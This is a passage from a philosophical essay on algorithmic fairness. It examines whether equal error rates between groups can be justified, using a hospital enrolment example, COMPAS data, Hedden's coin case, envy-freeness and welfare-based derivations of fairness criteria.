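Whether the objection applies depends on the size of this harm. Suppose each point by which Blue's error exceeds Red's hurts Blue as much as s points of error. Moving from (0.23, 0.28) to (0.31, 0.31) then changes Blue's total harm from 0.28 + 0.05s to 0.31, so Blue gains if s is above 0.6. The objection then no longer applies, because the change helps somebody.

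But levelling down can also express contempt. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, a decision the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. Closing the pools took them away from everyone and still insulted Black residents. Blue patients might likewise resent a hospital that equalised errors by harming Red patients when it could have improved Blue's records. Most patients never learn their group's error rate, so the case for levelling down to prevent stigma is strongest where the rates are public.

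Requiring equal errors could also push a hospital to collect better data. Suppose the two groups are equally large and better records would turn the three-cell example into the balanced variant. A hospital free to minimise its overall error would then cut it from 25.5% to 19.5%, a drop of 6 points. A hospital required to equalise errors would cut its overall error from 31% to 20.7%, a drop of 10.3 points.

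Until the records improve, however, patients are worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this tactic with the decision of Benton County, Oregon, to temporarily suspend all marriage licences during the dispute over same-sex marriage. They doubt that the argument covers much current practice, because most levelling down in machine learning is unintentional and invisible, and so puts no pressure on anyone.

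### Better data for the disadvantaged group

The conflict may disappear if the hospital improves its information about Blue. Liang and colleagues cite less accurate records for low-income patients as one way inputs can become skewed. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend collecting more representative records or expanding the service itself.

In the three-cell example, a fairly small improvement in the test would close the gap. Out of 1,000 Blue patients, cell 2 contains 90 who do not need care and cell 3 contains 90 who do. Suppose a better test moved 25 of the patients who need care from cell 3 to cell 2, and 25 of those who do not from cell 2 to cell 3. If the hospital still enrolled only cell 2, it would make 50 fewer mistakes among Blue patients and no more among Red ones. Both groups would then have an error of 0.23, whereas levelling down closes the gap by adding mistakes in both.

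If the hospital may use group identity, Red's error is only 0.13, and the test would have to re-sort 150 Blue patients to bring Blue's error down to the same level. A smaller improvement would still help Blue but leave a gap between the groups.

More records of the same kind may not be enough. They help the hospital estimate how many Blue patients in each cell need care, but moving patients to more suitable cells takes new or more accurate measurements. Some differences in need may be impossible to predict with any measurement the hospital can make.

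## Whether a utility representation justifies a fairness criterion

A regulator who requires equal error rates has to explain why, especially if the requirement makes both groups worse off. One possible answer is that the resulting classifier maximises a reasonable utility. Written out, the argument is:

1. A group's error measures what matters for that group.
2. A reasonable preference over error pairs respects fairness-accuracy dominance.
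3. Every feasible pair that no other feasible pair dominates maximises some simple utility.
4. A criterion that selects such a pair is therefore justified.

Liang and colleagues proved the third statement but do not draw the conclusion, which also requires assuming that maximising some simple utility is enough to justify a choice.

### What the theorem rules out

In the three-cell example, the theorem applies to the Red-best point (0.13, 0.48), the Blue-best point (0.23, 0.28), the equal-error point (0.31, 0.31), and every pair on the frontier between them. If the argument worked, it would justify all of these. The theorem gives a regulator a reason to reject dominated pairs, such as (0.40, 0.40), but no reason to prefer one frontier point, or one criterion, to another.

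The weights behind a choice can also be indefensible. A hospital that counts Red's errors 100 times as heavily as Blue's chooses the Red-best point. So does a hospital that wants Blue patients to suffer and minimises e_r − 0.1e_b, which is 0.082 at the Red-best point and 0.202 at the Blue-best point. The second hospital's preference violates dominance, but its choice is on the frontier, so by the theorem some utility that satisfies dominance also selects it. A hospital would have to defend particular weights to justify its choice.

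### One criterion, many datasets

A fairness criterion applies to many datasets, whereas the theorem applies to one feasible set at a time and lets the weights change from one set to the next. A utility represents a criterion only if the same weights select the criterion's pair of errors in every feasible set. The worst-group criterion meets this condition with all three weights equal to 1, but equalising errors does not.

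Suppose half of each group needs care. A test identifies need perfectly, except that it comes back blank for a share u of Blue patients, half of whom need care. If the hospital follows the test, the errors are (0, u/2). The hospital will be wrong about half the blanks whatever it does, so it can close the gap only by disobeying the test for other patients. If it does so for a share a of them, the errors become

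(a, u/2 + a(1 − u)),

which are equal only when a is ½. The smallest-gap point is therefore (0.5, 0.5), no better than tossing a coin for everyone. The slope of the frontier is 1 − u, so by the threshold formula, a designer with accuracy weights of 1 chooses equality only if γ_f is at least 2/u − 1.

| Share of blank results for Blue | Errors if the hospital follows the test | γ_f needed for equal errors |
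| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | (0, 0.05) | 19 |
| 1% | (0, 0.005) | 199 |
| 0.1% | (0, 0.0005) | 1,999 |

Whatever weight a designer places on the gap, the designer will follow the test if the share of blanks is small enough. No simple utility therefore matches the rule "equalise errors everywhere".

No continuous preference that respects dominance matches the rule either. As u shrinks, (0, u/2) approaches (0, 0). A designer who preferred (0.5, 0.5) to (0, u/2) at every step would, by continuity, have to consider (0.5, 0.5) at least as good as (0, 0), which dominates it. The egalitarian preference produces the rule in every dataset, but it is discontinuous.

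A defender of equal errors could let γ_f vary between problems, setting it at 2.2 for the three-cell example and 199 for a test with 1% blanks. But that weight would reflect how hard the gap is to close, not how bad it is, so it would restate the demand for equality without supporting it. Capping the gap at one percentage point, instead of requiring equality, still forces errors of (0.40, 0.41) on a test with 10% blanks.

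### Inframarginality

The argument also assumes that group errors measure what matters for each group. These errors can differ even if a hospital treats everyone by the same standard. In the version of the three-cell example where Blue has Red's positive rates but keeps its own shares, enrolling every patient with more than a 50% chance of needing care gives errors of (0.13, 0.16), even though no patient would get a different decision by belonging to the other group.

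Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the cut-off. Error rates average over everyone, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. This is the problem of inframarginality, which first arose in tests of human decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than White ones, the lender may be holding them to a higher standard. But *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains that repayment rates can also differ without discrimination if the groups have different risks.

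Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that equal error rates are a poor standard of fairness. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. Suppose detention is justified when the risk of such an offence is at least 25%. The rule that equalises false-positive rates with the least loss of utility then detains Black defendants from a risk of 31% and White defendants from 17%. (The paper's text swaps these thresholds, which contradicts its own conclusion that the threshold for White defendants is too strict.) This rule would detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Both groups would be worse off if violent crime mostly harms the offender's own community.

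In the two-error model, one rule is best for both groups here, and only a concern for the gap could justify choosing another. Corbett-Davies and Goel in effect argue for setting γ_f to zero. They accept that past discrimination helped create the differences in risk, but they deny that changing the risk scores is a good remedy.

They also doubt that a high error rate shows a lack of good information about a group. In their model, the area under the curve, which measures how well scores separate people who reoffend from people who don't, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, yet the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Discarding information about Black defendants equalised the false-positive rates, but only after their area under the curve had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Requiring equal false-positive rates could therefore reward worse data,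 contrary to the hope that it would push developers to collect better data.

### Errors and welfare

A group's error rate can fall while its members become worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging more Black people with minor drug offences. Suppose a court detains 30 of the 100 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a false-positive rate of 30%. If prosecutors charge 100 more Black people who would not commit a violent crime, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 15%. Nobody is better off, and the 100 additional defendants now face criminal charges.

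People may also want the algorithm to misclassify them, but misclassification loss counts such errors as harms. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, point out that a defendant who will reoffend would prefer a low-risk label, and that a college applicant wants a place whether or not the college would be right to offer one.

A designer can answer part of this by choosing another loss. The theorem holds for any loss that depends on the decision, the person's type and the group, so a hospital could estimate how much each kind of mistake harms patients and use those estimates as the loss. This would not remove inframarginality, because average harm also depends on how risk is distributed, and it would not count harms that happen before the decision, such as the drug charges.

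Changing the loss also does not address how people's behaviour can respond to the classifier, a problem Patty and Penn study in detail. Suppose anyone can become creditworthy by making an effort. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and the cost of the effort is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender sees a signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Lender's policy | Chance of a loan with effort | Chance without effort | Share making the effort | Error rate |
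| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the signal | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the signal with probability ½, otherwise reject | 40% | 10% | 30% | 25% |

Rejecting everyone produces no errors, because nobody has a reason to become creditworthy. It is the best of the three policies by error rate, even though it is the worst for applicants. The last row also shows that errors are no longer linear in the decision probabilities. With fixed behaviour, mixing the first two policies equally would give an error rate of 10%, the average of their rates, but here it gives 25%. The feasible set may therefore not be convex, and the proof that every frontier point maximises a simple utility no longer works.

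### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) uses an artificial example to argue that almost none of the usual criteria are necessary for fairness. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random to one of two rooms, here called Red and Blue. An algorithm reports the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In Red, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Blue, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, which is the expected number.

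| | Red | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in and makes the best possible use of the only relevant fact about them. Hedden calls it perfectly fair, yet it violates ten of the paper's eleven criteria, all except calibration within groups, even though the rooms have equal base rates.

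In the two-error model, the algorithm's error pair is (0.20, 0.40), which is the best point for both rooms. A designer with γ_f above γ_r would want to reverse the prediction for a random third of the people in Red, to reach (0.40, 0.40). If Hedden is right, that designer would make a fair algorithm unfair.

Hedden evaluates predictions, whereas the two-error model evaluates decisions. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and Hedden allows that changing how people act on the prediction, or changing the wider society, may be a better remedy than changing the prediction. But Hedden also argues that attaching payoffs to the predictions would not make the coin case unfair, so the difference between predictions and decisions does not alone justify treating the gap between the groups' errors as a measure of unfairness.

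Other critics deny that the example carries over to people. In *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck summarises a reply written with three co-authors. They consider it morally important that a prediction about a person usually relies on how similar people behaved, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. Hedden's paper offers a partial answer: if the people in any real population are assigned to rooms at random, any calibrated algorithm's error rates may still differ between the rooms, though nobody suffers unfairness because of their room. However, a random room has no effect on a person's record, while race or sex may have shaped much of it.

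Patty and Penn give a reason for equal error rates that depends on this point. They call an algorithm envy-free if nobody who is about to be classified would rather belong to the other group. If people's preferences do not depend on their group, an envy-free yes-or-no classifier must have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate for both groups. Equal rates also give both groups the same incentive to make an effort.

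Suppose a wrong prediction of heads harms the person it is about. Someone whose coin will land tails has a 40% chance of getting that prediction in Blue and a 30% chance in Red. Such a person in Blue seems to have reason to envy Red, unless they would keep the same coin after moving. Patty and Penn hold a person's behaviour fixed and let the evidence about it vary with the group, whereas Hedden's example holds the evidence fixed. Patty and Penn's comparison seems more apt for a hospital that keeps poor records on Blue patients, because a Blue patient with the same illness would have had a better record as a member of Red.

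Patty and Penn also study envy after the decision, meaning that a person who has been classified wishes to be in the other group. They show that in yes-or-no problems, there is no such envy if and only if decisions are equally informative about both groups. The COMPAS dispute then looks like a conflict between fairness before and after the decision, and no theorem about utility settles which should take priority.

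### Calibration, improvability and evidence

Calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's test, is also open to dispute. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary decisions, such as hiring, unfairly biased, and sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Calibration is also easy to abuse. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas.

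Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's standard, as the encyclopedia describes it, fits the frontier better than a fixed weight on the gap. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved for that group without unreasonable losses for the advantaged one. This standard does not make the coin algorithm unfair, because nobody can predict Blue's coins better. The Red-best point in the three-cell example may be unfair, because Blue's error could fall by 20 points if Red's rose by 10. The standard does not support moving on to equal errors of 0.31, because that would not help Blue. It also does not specify how much loss to the advantaged group is reasonable for a given gain to the disadvantaged one.

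In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that satisfying a fairness criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, because both claims have counterexamples. Auditors treat a criterion as necessary when they condemn a system for violating it, and developers treat it as sufficient when they train a model to satisfy it. Fleisher holds that a violation is at most evidence of unfairness, and that how strong that evidence is depends on the task and on what else people know about the system.

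If this is right, the gap belongs in an audit but perhaps not in a utility function. A hospital may discover from a gap that it has neglected Blue's records. If it then closes the gap by making more mistakes about Red patients, it removes the evidence of the neglect without correcting it.

### Two older disputes about representation

Economists have had a similar argument about Harsanyi's theorem. Under this theorem, an observer who satisfies certain axioms ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities are only numbers representing people's choices between lotteries. Utilitarians add up well-being, and the theorem does not show that the numbers measure it. John Weymark developed the objection formally in 1991. If well-being is a nonlinear function of the numbers, their sum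 does not measure total well-being.

The same can happen with errors. A designer who minimises e_r + e_b is indifferent between (0.1, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3). Suppose the harm to a group grows with the square of its error, perhaps because patients stop trusting a hospital that is often wrong. Total harm is then 0.26 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second. The designer's utility is a plain sum of errors, but choosing by it need not minimise total harm.

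Harsanyi's defenders reply that choices under risk are a good guide to how much things matter to people. The philosopher John Broome went further and suggested that the idea of an amount of good may get its meaning from how we weigh goods against each other in such choices. Group errors may offer a firmer starting point than lottery utilities, because a group's error is already an average over people. If every wrong decision does the same harm, total harm is proportional to the number of errors, but a designer needs evidence from patients to know whether the harms are equal.

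Philosophers of decision theory have a parallel dispute. The standard theorems in that field show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and utilities. Many writers infer that such a person really has those degrees of belief and desires, or that a rational person ought to maximise expected utility. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that neither conclusion follows. One difficulty, which Lyle Zynda had raised earlier, is that the same preferences also fit someone whose degrees of belief are not probabilities, if they combine beliefs and desires by a different rule.

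These theorems at least start from a complete set of preferences, whereas the frontier theorem starts from a single choice. A hospital at the Blue-best point may be minimising average error, protecting the worse-off group, or copying another hospital. The theorem supplies weights in every case, but they may be unrelated to the hospital's reasons.

A utility representation is more useful for testing a fairness criterion than for justifying it. It shows how much extra error each group must bear for each percentage point by which the gap between their error rates narrows. A regulator who finds this increase too large has a reason to drop the criterion or to explain what the error rates leave out.

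### Starting from welfare

A fuller justification would derive the criterion from what is good for the people affected. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Hoda Heidari and colleagues imagined people choosing an algorithm without knowing who they would turn out to be. If these people dislike risk, they might rank algorithms by the average of b^α, where b is the benefit a person receives and α is between 0 and 1. A lower α gives more weight to those who benefit least. Heidari and colleagues showed how to add a minimum value of this average as a constraint in ordinary training.

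For a yes-or-no classifier, this approach gives no weight to gaps. If the benefit depends only on the decision and the person's need, raising it to a power only changes the values of the four possible outcomes. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, an unneeded place 0.81 and missed care 0.25. Missed care is then about four times as bad as an unneeded place, and raising the values to the power α = ½ makes it five times as bad. The average is still linear in the decision probabilities, so the ranking is still utilitarian, but with a different loss. It weights the groups by their population shares, and γ_f is zero.

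Rawls's veil leads to a different choice, because people behind it have no probabilities and try to make the worst position as good as possible. If the positions are the two groups, they have the worst-group preference. In the balanced variant with equally large groups and misclassification loss, people behind the first veil choose (0.23, 0.16) and people behind Rawls's choose (0.207, 0.207). Anyone who uses the veil to justify a criterion must first defend their assumptions about what people behind it know and whether they imagine being a random patient or a typical member of a group.

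Violet Chen, John Hooker and Derek Leben asked in 2024 which parity criteria follow from alpha fairness, a well-known welfare function. The function sums u^(1−α)/(1−α) over individuals, where u is a person's welfare, and uses the logarithm of u when α is 1. It is utilitarian at α = 0, and as α grows it approaches a rule that considers only the worst-off. They found that alpha fairness supports equal selection rates or equalised odds under certain conditions but often requires departing from both, and that equal predictive value is of limited use.

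A small example shows how sensitive the case for parity is to its assumptions. A lender has one loan to give to one of two applicants. The loan would raise the Red applicant's welfare from 1 to 2 or the Blue applicant's from 0.5 to 1. At α = 0 the loan should go to Red, who gains more. At α = 2 the gains become 0.5 for Red and 1 for Blue, so it should go to Blue. At α = 1 the gains are equal because the loan would double either applicant's welfare. If everyone in each group were like these applicants and loans were scarce, equal selection rates would be among the best policies only at α = 1. The derivation therefore justifies parity only for someone who can defend both that value of α and the welfare estimates.

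Joachim Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connects fairness criteria to philosophical theories of justice to expose the moral choices they contain. In work with Corinna Hertweck and others, Baumann separated three such choices: how to measure what a decision does for a person, which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and how the benefit should be distributed among them. Under equal selection rates, every member of both groups has the same claim, whereas under equal opportunity only people who merit the benefit, such as patients in need, have a claim. Both criteria require equality, but the same measure of benefit could instead be combined with priority for the worse-off or a guaranteed minimum.

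This makes it easier to see what some disagreements are about. In the earlier example with 100 patients in each group, the hospital misclassified 20% of each group but missed 25% of Red patients in need and 50% of Blue ones. Whether that is fair depends on whether wrongly enrolling someone without need should count in the comparison. The framework makes this question explicit, but answering it requires an account of what the extra-care programme is for.

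Satisfying several criteria at once does not avoid these choices, because no finite checklist certifies fairness in general, even when the groups have equal base rates. The proof by Smola and Smola treats the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and each test as a direction. A classifier passes a test if the arrow has no component in that direction. If it passes every test on the list but the groups still differ, it fails a test in the arrow's own direction, which the list does not cover.

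The result is less bleak for simple data. In the three-cell example, each group has as many members in cell 2 as in cell 3, so a test that compares those cells detects no difference between the groups. A second test compares the shares in cell 1, which are 20% for Red and 40% for Blue. With only three cells, groups that pass both tests must have the same distribution. In richer data, a few well-chosen tests may still detect most of the difference. In Smola and Smola's COMPAS experiment, the difference left after the best two tests was too small to measure.

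The theorem also depends on what fairness means. Smola and Smola equate it with the groups having the same distribution of data. In Hedden's example, the labels are distributed differently across rooms, so some test will always fail, even though the algorithm gives everyone the prediction that their own coin supports. Someone who thinks the algorithm is fair can accept the theorem and conclude that the failed test was measuring something other than fairness.
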